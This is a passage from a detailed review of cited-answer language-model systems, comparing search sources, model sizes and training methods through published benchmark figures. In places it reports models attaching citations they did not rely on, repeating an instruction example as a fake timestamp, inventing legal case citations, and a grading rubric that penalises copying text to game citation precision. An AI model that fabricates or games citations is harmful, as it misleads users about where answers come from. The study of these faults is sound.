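A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the passage in making the claim. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model writes a fact it learned in training and then attaches a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and co-authors found many such citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. This can easily happen in GopherCite, which writes the answer before the quote. FRONT writes the quote first, so the quote can influence the answer, but the mismatches that led to its second training stage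 show that the model could also answer without relying on it.

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the difference on models that accept text, images, audio and video. OmniTrace divides the input into units, such as a passage, an image or a second of sound. For each unit, it adds up the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. It then estimates that the model used the units with the highest totals.

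To check the estimate, Yan and colleagues kept the model's answer fixed, replaced a set of units $H$ with blank text, silence or black images, and measured how much less probable the answer became. For an answer of $T$ tokens and an input $x$, the drop is

$$\Delta(H) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x_{\setminus H}, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

They then subtracted the average drop caused by hiding the same number of randomly chosen units. In a separate run, they asked the model to cite its sources after each sentence and hid the cited units instead.

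With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the traced units had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited units on document questions and 3.1 times the effect on audio questions. On video questions, the two had the same effect. Some citations were plainly made up. Of the 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions.

The results are mixed for documents, the case closest to the systems described here. The passages and images that Qwen cited mattered more than random ones. For single sentences, Yan and colleagues found that hiding the cited sources had nearly the same effect as hiding the traced ones (0.349 against 0.376), though the first figure covers only answers that contained citations. With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited documents mattered more than the traced ones. The models cited source numbers and time spans, and nobody appears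 to have run this test on a system trained to write verbatim quotes.

Defenders of quoting can reply that Menick and colleagues offered the quote only as a way to check the answer, not to explain the model. The reply is sound when the purpose is checking. Someone who wants to know who first recorded "Act Naturally" needs a reliable source that names Buck Owens, whether or not the model relied on that source.

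The reply does not cover another promise from developers. Langlais and colleagues say that correcting a source will immediately correct the answers based on it, which they see as an advantage for regulated companies. This is true only if the model relies on the source. If it answers from memory and then looks for a matching quote, it may give the same answer after the correction, with a quote that fits it less well. A company could test this by editing the quoted passage and asking the question again.

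## Did the gains depend on Google Search?

GopherCite and Sparrow could quote only what Google Search returned. Menick and colleagues chose a commercial search engine because it covers the whole web, stays up to date and is convenient. If Google was responsible for most of GopherCite's 80% score, a group searching an old copy of Wikipedia could not match it, however good its model. The available results suggest that an open search index can largely replace Google, at least for short factual questions. But nobody appears to have published a direct comparison that changes only the search source.

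### What Google supplied

Google gave GopherCite access to the whole web, a ranking that narrowed it to ten pages or fewer, and recent versions of those pages. It also chose which passage of each page the model saw. Web pages are often too long for the model's input, so GopherCite used Google's snippet to select the part to show, and its software dropped any page in which it could not find a close match for the snippet. ALCE's open retrievers choose the page and the passage in one step, because its corpora are already divided into 100-word passages.

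A current index and wide coverage matter more for some questions than for others. Menick and colleagues give "which country got the most medals in the last winter olympics?" as an example that needs a current index. Such an index can help little on NaturalQuestions, since every test question already had an answer in the 2018 Wikipedia. ELI5's explanatory questions aren't guaranteed to have answers there, so wide coverage should matter more for them.

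### GopherCite limited to Wikipedia

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite with only Wikipedia pages, on the same 115 NaturalQuestions questions as the main result. They compared it with FiD-DPR, an existing question-answering system with an open retriever. All GopherCite rows below use the fine-tuned generator without reinforcement learning, and the ranges are 90% intervals.

| System | Documents | Answers accepted, of 115 | Supported and plausible |
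|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-DPR | Wikipedia | 67 | 58.3% ± 7.6 |
| GopherCite, first answer | Wikipedia | 67 | 58.3% ± 7.6 |
| GopherCite, first answer | Whole web | 58 | 50.4% ± 7.7 |
| GopherCite, best of 64 | Wikipedia | 86 | 74.8% ± 6.7 |
| GopherCite, best of 64 | Whole web | 92 | 80.0% ± 6.1 |

With a single answer, GopherCite did better using Wikipedia than using the whole web, by nine questions. When the reward model chose among 64 answers, GopherCite did better using the whole web, by six questions. This is plausibly because the web contains both worse and better pages than Wikipedia. A single answer may come from a bad page, but with 64 answers the reward model can choose one from a better page.

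Neither difference is large enough to rely on. If the two versions are treated as independent samples of $n$ questions, the 90% margin on the difference between their rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$1.645 \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The gap is 7.8 points for single answers, with a margin of error of 10.8 points, and 5.2 points for the best of 64, with a margin of 9.1. For the best of 64, the true difference could therefore be anything from a four-point advantage for Wikipedia to a 14-point advantage for the whole web. Even the full set of 307 questions would have left a margin of about 5.5 points. Both versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more sensitive. But a six-question lead would be distinguishable from chance only if the two versions received different verdicts on about ten questions or fewer.

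The results in the Wikipedia rows probably still relied on Google. Menick and colleagues do not state how they found the pages for these rows, but for much of their NaturalQuestions data they used Google restricted to Wikipedia. If they did the same here, Google still ranked the pages and supplied the snippets, so the comparison tests only the effect of changing the range of pages available. The generator had also learned to quote from pages that Google found.

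FiD-DPR is the only system in the table that clearly works without Google. Its retriever, DPR, searches Wikipedia passages, and its generator, FiD, was trained on NaturalQuestions. As evidence, Menick and colleagues showed raters the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer's exact words, even if the passage didn't make clear that those words answered the question. Even with this crude choice of evidence, raters accepted as many answers from FiD-DPR as from the Wikipedia version of GopherCite without reranking. The table doesn't include a system that combines DPR's passages with GopherCite's generator and reward model, which would have isolated the effect of Google's ranking.

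### How much a better retriever helps

ALCE doesn't use Google. For its Wikipedia questions, Gao and colleagues compared DPR with a newer open retriever, GTR. Both convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then return the passages whose numbers best match the question's. ChatGPT answered more correctly and cited better with GTR's passages than with DPR's, so the quality of the ranking affects the citations.

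But ChatGPT also failed to use much of what the search found. The top five passages contained 56.8% of the reference answers in ASQA, and ChatGPT's responses included 40.4%. Even if all its correct answers came from the passages, ChatGPT missed nearly three in ten of the answers they contained. Gao and colleagues then gave it five ideal passages, which together contained as many of the answers as the top 100 retrieved passages. Its responses still left out some of those answers.

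Giving ChatGPT more passages barely changed its score. A version with a longer context window scored 36.1% with five passages, 36.7% with ten and 36.1% with 20. GPT-4 gained about three points with 20 passages instead of five. In 2023, a perfect search engine would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. GPT-4's improvement suggests that models that read long inputs well have more to gain from good search.

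Search was a bigger weakness on ELI5, where Gao and colleagues used BM25, an older formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Poor retrieval may be why *CAGE* classed most of these questions as unanswerable. Judges accepted two thirds of the ELI5 answers from GopherCite, which used Google. The questions and judges differed, so this comparison does not measure Google's advantage, but an advantage is most likely on explanatory questions.

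WebGLM still used Google to find pages and an open retriever, Contriever, to choose five paragraphs from them. In a check on 200 questions, Liu and colleagues found that only 68.6% of Contriever's paragraphs were relevant. When GPT-3 wrote answers from the same paragraphs, it picked out the relevant ones with 90.2% accuracy. They therefore retrained Contriever to predict how much of a paragraph's wording would overlap with GPT-3's answer.

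Liu and colleagues report that this raised Contriever's accuracy at ordering pairs of paragraphs from 18.54% to 69.36%. TF-IDF, a simple word-matching method, scored 46.85%. The size of the gain is misleading because the "correct" order came from word overlap with the answer, with no human judgement of relevance. The original Contriever had also selected the paragraphs, so it had to separate ones it already rated highly.

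The starting figure is also odd. A retriever that gets fewer than one pair in five right should put the paragraphs in nearly reverse order, yet the original Contriever's rank correlation with the correct order was about zero (−1.6 on a scale from −100 to 100). The retrained version reached 62.3, a clear improvement on this narrow task. This does not show that WebGLM could work without Google, because Google had found every page the paragraphs came from.

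WebGLM also provides a rough test of how much answers improve with better references. Raters scored the relevance of its references at 1.98 out of 3, compared with 2.51 for those of the largest WebGPT model. Yet WebGLM's generator scored only 0.07 points higher for correctness with WebGPT's references than the complete WebGLM system did with its own. The two correctness scores come from separate tests, so the comparison is approximate.

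Self-RAG relied less on commercial search. *Self-RAG* reports that the model used Contriever as its default retriever, but also received five results from a web search engine for biographies and short open-domain questions. Commercial search therefore gave it some help on PopQA. On ASQA, it used only ALCE's Wikipedia passages, so its citation scores there did not depend on commercial search. A 13-billion-parameter model can therefore cite reasonably well without a commercial search engine, although this result doesn't show how much better it would do with one.

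### Searching an open copy of the web

Wikipedia is a small part of what Google covers, but researchers can now search much larger collections. *ClueWeb22* (2022) is a research collection of ten billion pages sampled from those a commercial search engine's crawlers had found. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service over ClueWeb22's most-visited section, which has about 87 million pages in English, and over more than 180 million pages from FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of a public web crawl.

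Ning and colleagues' test comes closest to the missing comparison. They ran several "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report, on the same 1,000 questions, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with the open ClueWeb22 index. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the reports. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for the two systems that cite their sources and that the researchers could run both ways.

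| System and search | Key points covered | Support for cited claims | Claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, commercial | 60.6 | 89.1 | 94.3 |
| GPT-Researcher, open | 64.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 |
| OpenDeepSearch, commercial | 32.9 | 85.9 | 97.8 |
| OpenDeepSearch, open | 42.8 | 81.3 | 94.8 |

Both systems covered more of the key points with the open index, but their citations supported the claims slightly less well. The gain in coverage is doubtful because the test favors the open index. The questions come from Bing's search logs, and the key points come from pages that users clicked, which are in ClueWeb22. A commercial engine might return equally good pages that make different points and get no credit for those points.

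The citation scores do not have this bias. Support fell by about four points for both systems, a small drop but probably more than chance on 1,000 questions. If GopherCite lost as much, its 80% would drop to about 76%. This estimate is rough because deep research systems write their own queries and can search again after a poor result, whereas GopherCite sent Google the user's question once. The averages also leave out a lot of change on individual questions. Ning and colleagues found that a system's citation score with one search source was a poor guide to its score on the same question with the other.

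ClueWeb22 also relies partly on commercial search. Its makers chose pages for the most-visited section partly by a search engine's estimate of how likely each page was to satisfy users, and they filtered out spam. Even an open retriever benefits from those choices when it searches ClueWeb22. FineWeb would be a stricter test, but Ning and colleagues used ClueWeb22 for the comparison because it fits the questions better.

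Other groups have built fixed collections around particular questions. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find without persistent web browsing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs 830 of them with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which includes the evidence for each answer and misleading documents that resemble it. Researchers can then change the retriever or the model separately and measure the effect of each. But since the collection always contains the evidence, they cannot use it to measure how much a search engine gains by covering the whole web.

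Later versions make the search more realistic. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) criticises the 100,000-document collection as relatively small and moves the task to all of Wikipedia. According to *CORE* (2026), another version uses the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions with ClimbMix, a web corpus of 400 billion tokens built independently of the benchmark. The evidence for a question may be missing from such a corpus, as it may be from the web. These benchmarks mainly score short answers and document retrieval, so they do not replace ALCE's citation scores.

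### Access to search

Commercial search makes results hard to repeat, and it can also be hard to access. Ning and colleagues note that the services often charge a subscription or strictly limit use, and that outsiders learn little about how they rank pages. The *DeepResearchGym* service is free for research. Anyone can use its FineWeb index immediately, but the ClueWeb22 index requires a signed licence that limits the data to research. A group can also download the ClueWeb22 section and run the search software itself.

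An open index can also let readers check citations after the cited web pages change or disappear. *DeepResearchGym* keeps the text of each page from when the crawler collected it, so a reader can compare the answer with the text that the system retrieved.

A cheaper compromise is to query a commercial engine once and save the results, so that everyone who uses them works from the same evidence. But the saved results go out of date, and a system that writes its own queries can't search beyond them.

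### Evidence that models find but don't use

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, took this approach to study why models give outdated answers even when a search has found the current one. They collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training data ended. In one test on 8 August 2026, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

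To separate the models' errors from the search engine's, Walters and colleagues saved ten results per question from Brave, a commercial search engine, and gave the same ten to Luna and six open-weight configurations. If the page with the correct answer was not among the ten, they added it. Every model could therefore reach the evidence, but some often answered from the snippets without opening a page. The share of searches answered this way ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8b.

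Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of the snippet-only cases and 2.3% of the cases where the model opened the page. Models may skip opening pages on particular kinds of question, so these rates don't prove that opening a page prevents these errors.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Models had to judge whether each of 50 outdated claims about sport was accurate. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the 50 when it had to find the right page in the search results, but none when Walters and colleagues put the page in the prompt. The figures for gpt-oss-20b were 11 of 47 and 1 of 50. Qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes kept to the old fact even when the prompt contained the new one.

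GopherCite avoided part of this problem because its model always received a long stretch of the page. Sparrow used short fragments, so it was closer to answering from snippets alone. An outside group that replaces Google also has to decide how much of each page the model reads, and the effects of a poor choice could be mistaken for those of a poor search engine.

### Citing with no search at all

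Some studies remove search and ask the model to name its sources from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on US case law. In one task, a model received a legal question based on a real court opinion and had to name the cases the court had cited, with the volume and page of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on the tasks that required naming cases still cited a specific case.

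A model gets no credit for a real and relevant case that the court did not cite, so a low score does not mean that the model invented every case. The models are also older than the current best ones. Still, GopherCite's blocking program rules out this kind of error, because it lets the model quote only from documents that the search has supplied.

Training can improve citation from memory. In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on a corpus of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents. Adding each document's title to the end of its text did little to improve citation. Artificial exercises in which the model had to give facts from a named document, or synthesize several documents and cite their titles, worked better. When the model answered a question, software restricted its citations to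 titles in the corpus.

| Model, with no search | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: correctness | ELI5: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, titles added to documents | 21.5 | 24.1 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with the exercises | 27.6 | 30.9 | 17.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 52.7 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1, a much stronger closed model, answered far more questions correctly but could not identify the sources of its answers. It was better at identifying sources on ASQA because Wikipedia articles are usually titled with the names of their subjects, which a model can guess. The web pages used for ELI5 often had no reliable titles until the researchers generated them, so GPT-4.1 could not have learned them.

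Even the trained model has far lower citation precision than the systems that search. ChatGPT's citation precision on ASQA was 72.5% with five retrieved passages, although that test used a different copy of Wikipedia and a different entailment model. The training would also be hard to scale, because the exercises added seven times as many tokens as the 390 million in the *CitePretrain* corpus, and ClimbMix alone is about a thousand times larger than that corpus.

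The same study tested the effect of search quality by giving a model five passages per question and gradually replacing BM25 results with results from a better retriever. Citing from memory worked better than citing the retrieved passages when the mix was poorest, but worse when it was best. The choice of retriever evidently matters a great deal when the alternative is bad enough. For GopherCite, it remains unclear whether a good open retriever is close enough to Google to give equally good results.

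### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one generator, one reward model and one set of questions, and change only the search. Four sources would be enough:

- Google over the whole web
- Google restricted to Wikipedia
- an open retriever over Wikipedia
- the same open retriever over an open web crawl

Comparing the two versions of Google would show how much wider coverage helps. Comparing Google with the open retriever on Wikipedia would show how much Google's ranking helps, if both search copies of Wikipedia from the same date. Testing the open crawl would show how much of the gain an outside group could recover without a commercial service.

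Each of the four versions should give the generator the same number of pages and the same amount of text. All four should first use the same method to select passages, with Google's snippets tested separately, because otherwise the ranking and the choice of passage would change together. The researchers should train the reward model on answers based on all four sources, because GopherCite's was trained mainly on answers based on Google results, which could give Google an advantage in the reranking. They should also save every search result so that others can repeat the test after the live results change.

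The questions should ask for explanations and cover recent events as well as facts from Wikipedia. An unpaired comparison would need more than 800 rated questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at GopherCite's level of performance. That is over seven times as many as Menick and colleagues had. Comparing verdicts question by question would reduce the number needed.

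## Did the gains depend on a 280-billion-parameter model?

An outside group can buy search results or build an index, but in 2022 few organisations could train or even run a model of Gopher's size. If GopherCite's results required 280 billion parameters, the small open systems could not match them.

Model size may have mattered more in 2022 than it does now, because small models have improved. A small model may also be enough to answer questions but still need a large one to produce its training data.

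### GopherCite's own test of size

Menick and colleagues fine-tuned generators with 1.4, 7 and 280 billion parameters, all from the Gopher family. Each generated up to 64 answers per question, and the same 7-billion-parameter reward model selected among them, so differences in scores should come from the generator. Scores rose clearly with size, and the largest model did best both on the supported-and-plausible rating and when raters compared its answers with the dataset's reference answers.

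This is the most direct evidence that size mattered, but it covers only the short factual questions of NaturalQuestions. It also includes no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so it can't show whether an intermediate size would have been enough.

The test also compared the models at equal numbers of answers, although the computation needed to write an answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Sixty-four answers from the 7-billion-parameter model therefore take about as much computation as 1.6 answers from the largest model. A group with a fixed computing budget would want to compare the small model's best of 64 answers with the large model's first or second attempt. Raters accepted the large model's first attempt only 50.4% of the time.

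A much smaller question-answering system, FiD-DPR, had already matched GopherCite without reranking. In DeepMind's Wikipedia comparison, FiD-DPR and GopherCite's first answer both scored 58.3%, and the published versions of FiD-DPR's generator had at most 770 million parameters. But FiD had trained on NaturalQuestions. When Gao and colleagues tested a fine-tuned FiD on ALCE and attached citations afterwards, it trailed the large language models on correctness and citations and failed to generalise. A small model of that period could learn one kind of question well, so GopherCite's size may have mattered more for the range of questions it could answer than for its NaturalQuestions score.

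### Sparrow, with a quarter of the parameters

Sparrow, DeepMind's next system, is the best evidence against the need for 280 billion parameters, because its generator has 70 billion. Glaese and colleagues compared it with GopherCite on the 121 ELI5 questions, and raters accepted 54% of Sparrow's answers (about 65) and 59% of GopherCite's (about 71). If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the 90% margin of error on the difference is about 10.5 points, so Sparrow could be about 15 points worse than GopherCite or 5 points better.

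In direct comparisons, raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, with a 90% interval of 56% to 70%. Part of that preference may come from the length of the evidence, because GopherCite's rating instructions favoured answers with less to read, and Sparrow's evidence never exceeded about 500 characters.

The two systems differ in more than the size of the generator. GopherCite chose among 16 answers and Sparrow among only four, which put Sparrow at a disadvantage. But Sparrow's reward models had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as GopherCite's, and Sparrow generated its own search queries. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla, the model underneath Sparrow, on more than four times as much text as it used for Gopher, so parameter count is a poor measure of the two models' relative ability.

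So 280 billion parameters were probably not necessary even in 2022. But a 70-billion-parameter model was still far too large for most university groups, and the comparison does not show how well a 7-billion-parameter Sparrow would have done.

### Size and instruction training in ALCE

Gao and colleagues' results for open-weight models help to separate the effect of size from that of instruction training, which teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. All the models in the table received passages and two worked examples, and none was trained specifically to cite. Scores are percentages.

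| Model | Passages | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: citation recall | ELI5: citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 3 | 26.9 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3 | 31.9 | 51.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 5 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 5 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 51.1 |

Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B trained further on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The two models are the same size and received the same number of passages, but Vicuna's citation recall on ASQA is 40 points higher. Gao and colleagues found that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from a passage but often cited the wrong source or none.

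The two Llama-2-Chat models differ mainly in size, and the larger one, with five times as many parameters, scores 24.5 points higher on ASQA. Instruction training added more than that on ASQA, but on ELI5 it added 12.5 points, while the increase in size added 21.

Comparisons across the two pairs are harder to interpret because the prompts differed. LLaMA and Vicuna could take in only 2,048 tokens, so they received three passages and shortened instructions. The Llama-2-Chat models and ChatGPT could take in about 4,000 tokens and received five passages. The number of passages probably matters little, since ChatGPT's recall on ASQA was still 72.8% with three. The shorter instructions may have worsened Vicuna's citations, because Gao and colleagues found that fuller ones improved the citations of instruction-trained models. Even so, Vicuna beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on ASQA,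 which suggests that the kind of instruction training also matters.

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's parameter count, so the model can't be compared with others by size. On ASQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on correctness but nearly 11 points lower on citation recall.

Recall fell from ASQA to ELI5 much more for small models than for large ones. The drop was about 70% for Vicuna, 39% for Llama-2-Chat 70B and 31% for ChatGPT. A likely reason is that a sentence in an ASQA answer often repeats one name or date from one Wikipedia passage, so a model that has learned the citation format can copy the fact and the passage number together. An ELI5 answer is an explanation that has to combine several facts, and the passages often lack some of them. The model then fills the gaps from memory and has no passage to cite for them.

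Small models can overcome this limit. FRONT, the 7-billion-parameter system that learned to quote before answering, later scored 58.6% on ELI5, above ChatGPT's score. Self-RAG, whose training included ASQA questions, scored only 22.3%. A small model's performance seems to depend on training with the right kind of question.

### Correct answers with incomplete citations

A model's citation recall on ALCE falls both when its answer is wrong and when its answer is correct but cites the wrong source. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) built a test that separates these two errors. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the researchers know the correct answer and which documents support it, so they don't need an entailment model.

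Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document gives Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model answers "1960", it is wrong whatever it cites, and they call this response failure. If it gives the correct date but does not cite the document about the capital, the reader cannot verify the whole answer, and they call this citation failure.

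Their main score is the share of the necessary documents that a model cites, measured only on questions it answers correctly. A cap on the number of citations prevents a model from raising its score by citing everything. The table gives results for 8 of the 18 models they tested. The one-document questions come from the RepliQA dataset, and the others come from MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs.

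| Model | One document: evidence cited | Several documents: correct answers | Several documents: evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 36.4 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 29.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5 | 29.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 50.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 54.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 68.6 | 87.0 |

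When one document is enough to answer a question, model size makes almost no difference above 3 billion parameters. GopherCite's task was of this kind because it drew each answer from a single page, but it also had to find the page and extract the quote.

The models still differ on questions that need several documents. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models answer more of these questions and cite more of the evidence. But Llama-3.3-70B does worse than Llama-3.1-8B on both counts, and much worse than Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, an advantage the Llama models did not have here.

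The last column can flatter a weak model, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. A model that gets only the easy ones right may find their evidence easy to cite too. A stricter score gives no credit for citations on wrong answers:

$$\text{credit per question} = \text{share answered correctly} \times \text{share of evidence cited when correct}$$

For Qwen3-8B this is 0.504 × 68.0, or about 34. Qwen3-32B scores 41, GPT-OSS-120B 47 and OpenAI's closed model, GPT-5.2, about 60. GPT-OSS-120B now ranks above Qwen3-32B, although it cites slightly less of the evidence when it is right. GPT-5.2 leads on either measure. The open-weight models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current ones can do.

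The models usually cited the document that contains the answer but missed those needed for earlier steps, such as identifying Kinshasa. Given the question and the correct answer, the Dragon retriever found 70.4% of the evidence on MuSiQue, more than Qwen3-8B cited.

Buchmann and Gurevych combined each model's own citations with a retriever's scores and the model's attention weights. They tested this on six open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The combination gave every model a higher average citation score than its written citations alone, and the models themselves needed no further training. A small model evidently has some information about its sources that is missing from its written citations, and software can recover part of it.

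### Small open systems against closed ones

Two open systems with 8 billion parameters search for documents and write long answers with citations, which is harder than choosing among 20 documents already supplied. Akari Asai, who led the work on Self-RAG, is a lead author of both.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about scientific literature using 45 million open-access papers, a commercial web search and a search service for scientific papers. The generator writes a draft and up to three comments on it, such as a request for results on another topic. It then revises the draft, searching again if a comment requires it, and finally adds citations where claims lack them. *Now in Nature*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), announced the work's journal publication in February 2026.

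The next table covers 100 computer-science questions. Correctness scores are based mostly on experts' lists of key points, and citation F1 combines recall and precision. "Passages only" means the model received retrieved passages and wrote a single draft.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no documents | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages only | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, passages only | 48.5 | 24.5 |
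| GPT-4o, passages only | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with its trained 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| PaperQA2, which uses GPT-4o | 45.6 | 48.0 |

The paper's main claim is that the 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o on correctness, but GPT-4o had no documents in that comparison. With retrieved passages, GPT-4o comes out slightly ahead. The citation results are better evidence for small models, since the 8-billion model cites better than GPT-4o does with the same drafting procedure. It also matches PaperQA2 on this question set, though it trails by four to six points on two of the other three. Much of the improvement comes from the drafting procedure, which nearly doubled the citation score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had no special training.

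Sixteen scientists also compared the answers with ones written by experts. They preferred the 8-billion-parameter version's answers 51% of the time and the GPT-4o version's 70% of the time. Length may have helped. The two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words, against 424 for the experts' answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

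Shao, Asai and colleagues went further in *DR Tulu* (2025), training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to plan its own searches, read pages and write long reports. The resulting model cites snippets of text, whereas most closed systems link only to a page. The table gives its score on a scientific literature test that includes citation quality, and its average across that test and three others.

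| System | Scientific literature | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu, after imitation only | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, final version | 88.3 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 61.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 with built-in search | 74.8 | 65.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 64.9 |

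On average, DR Tulu scores about the same as the two strongest closed systems of its time. It leads by a wide margin on scientific literature, where its snippets may have helped, but trails GPT-5 with built-in search on each of the other three tests. The averages are also inexact, because Shao and colleagues took some closed systems' scores from published leaderboards and based others on samples of 100 questions.

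Tongyi DeepResearch has nearly four times as many parameters as DR Tulu but scores far lower on average. Its developers trained it mainly on questions with short answers, and it writes no citations. Together, DR Tulu and OpenScholar are strong evidence that a group no longer needs a very large model to run a good citing system. However, neither paper used GopherCite's questions or its human rating, so they don't show that an 8-billion-parameter model would score 80% on GopherCite's evaluation.

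### Large models as teachers

A small model's performance may still depend on a large model that produced its training data. This was true of even the 1.4-billion-parameter generator in GopherCite's comparison of model sizes, because the 280-billion-parameter Gopher produced the project's first training answers. Menick and colleagues also tried to do without a large model's answers by using a template to fit the human annotations in NaturalQuestions into their answer format. The resulting models performed poorly, and their answers varied too little.

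Later work shows that the teacher can be smaller and open. WebGLM and Self-RAG relied on OpenAI's models, but Pleias-RAG learned from versions of Google's open-weight Gemma. OpenScholar's teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote questions from the abstracts of 10,000 papers and answered them with the full drafting procedure. It then compared its first and last drafts, kept the better one (the first about a fifth of the time), and discarded any answer it graded below 4.5 out of 5 for organisation or accuracy. Half of the student's training mix was existing general-purpose data, some of which may have come from closed models.

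Under the same procedure, the 8-billion-parameter student cited slightly better than its teacher on the computer-science questions, but the teacher did 5 to 12 points better on the other three question sets that require several papers. For this task, a 70-billion-parameter teacher was enough to train a useful small model, though not one that fully replaces the teacher.

DR Tulu depended on closed models at more stages. GPT-5 supplied the 16,000 examples of searching and answering that the student first learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed, in which GPT-4.1 wrote the grading criteria and GPT-4.1 mini applied them. Each answer $y$ to a question $x$ received the score

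$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and the grade $J$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose that an answer fully meets a criterion of weight 2 and half meets one of weight 1. It also shows a fault that carries a weight of −1. Its score is (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3, or 0.5.

At each training step, GPT-4.1 received several of the student's answers to a question, along with the search results for each, and wrote new criteria that distinguished good answers from bad ones. Some criteria penalized tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, much like the cheat Gao and colleagues had tried on ALCE. The software dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same.

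With the same search tools, GPT-5 averages 51.3, while the student averaged 53.9 after imitation alone and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The graders could guide the student that far partly because they could compare several answers and pool the evidence from several searches, which gave them more information than any single attempt had.

Reinforcement learning also took far more computing than imitation. The final run used 27,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, or about ten weeks on the team's 16 processors, whereas imitation took 136 hours. Shao and colleagues released their data, so another group can reuse GPT-5's examples without paying for GPT-5. But repeating the reinforcement learning would still require a capable model to write criteria and grade answers throughout the run.

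Human-written answers can also replace a teacher model's, at least on an easier task. Flan-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, learned to quote passages by training on the human-written answers in QuoteSum, but the task was easier because the writers worked from preselected passages. Nobody appears to have trained the same small model on answers from people and from teachers of several sizes, a comparison that would show how large a teacher has to be.

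## How much came from picking the best of many answers?

Reranking produced the largest gain that Menick and colleagues quantified, even though it only picks one of the answers a system has already written. A larger model or a better search engine improves the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers raters found supported and plausible when GopherCite used documents from the whole web.

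| Generator | Answer shown | NaturalQuestions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | First | 50.4% (58) | 36.4% (44) |
| Reinforcement learning | First | 60.9% (70) | 46.3% (56) |
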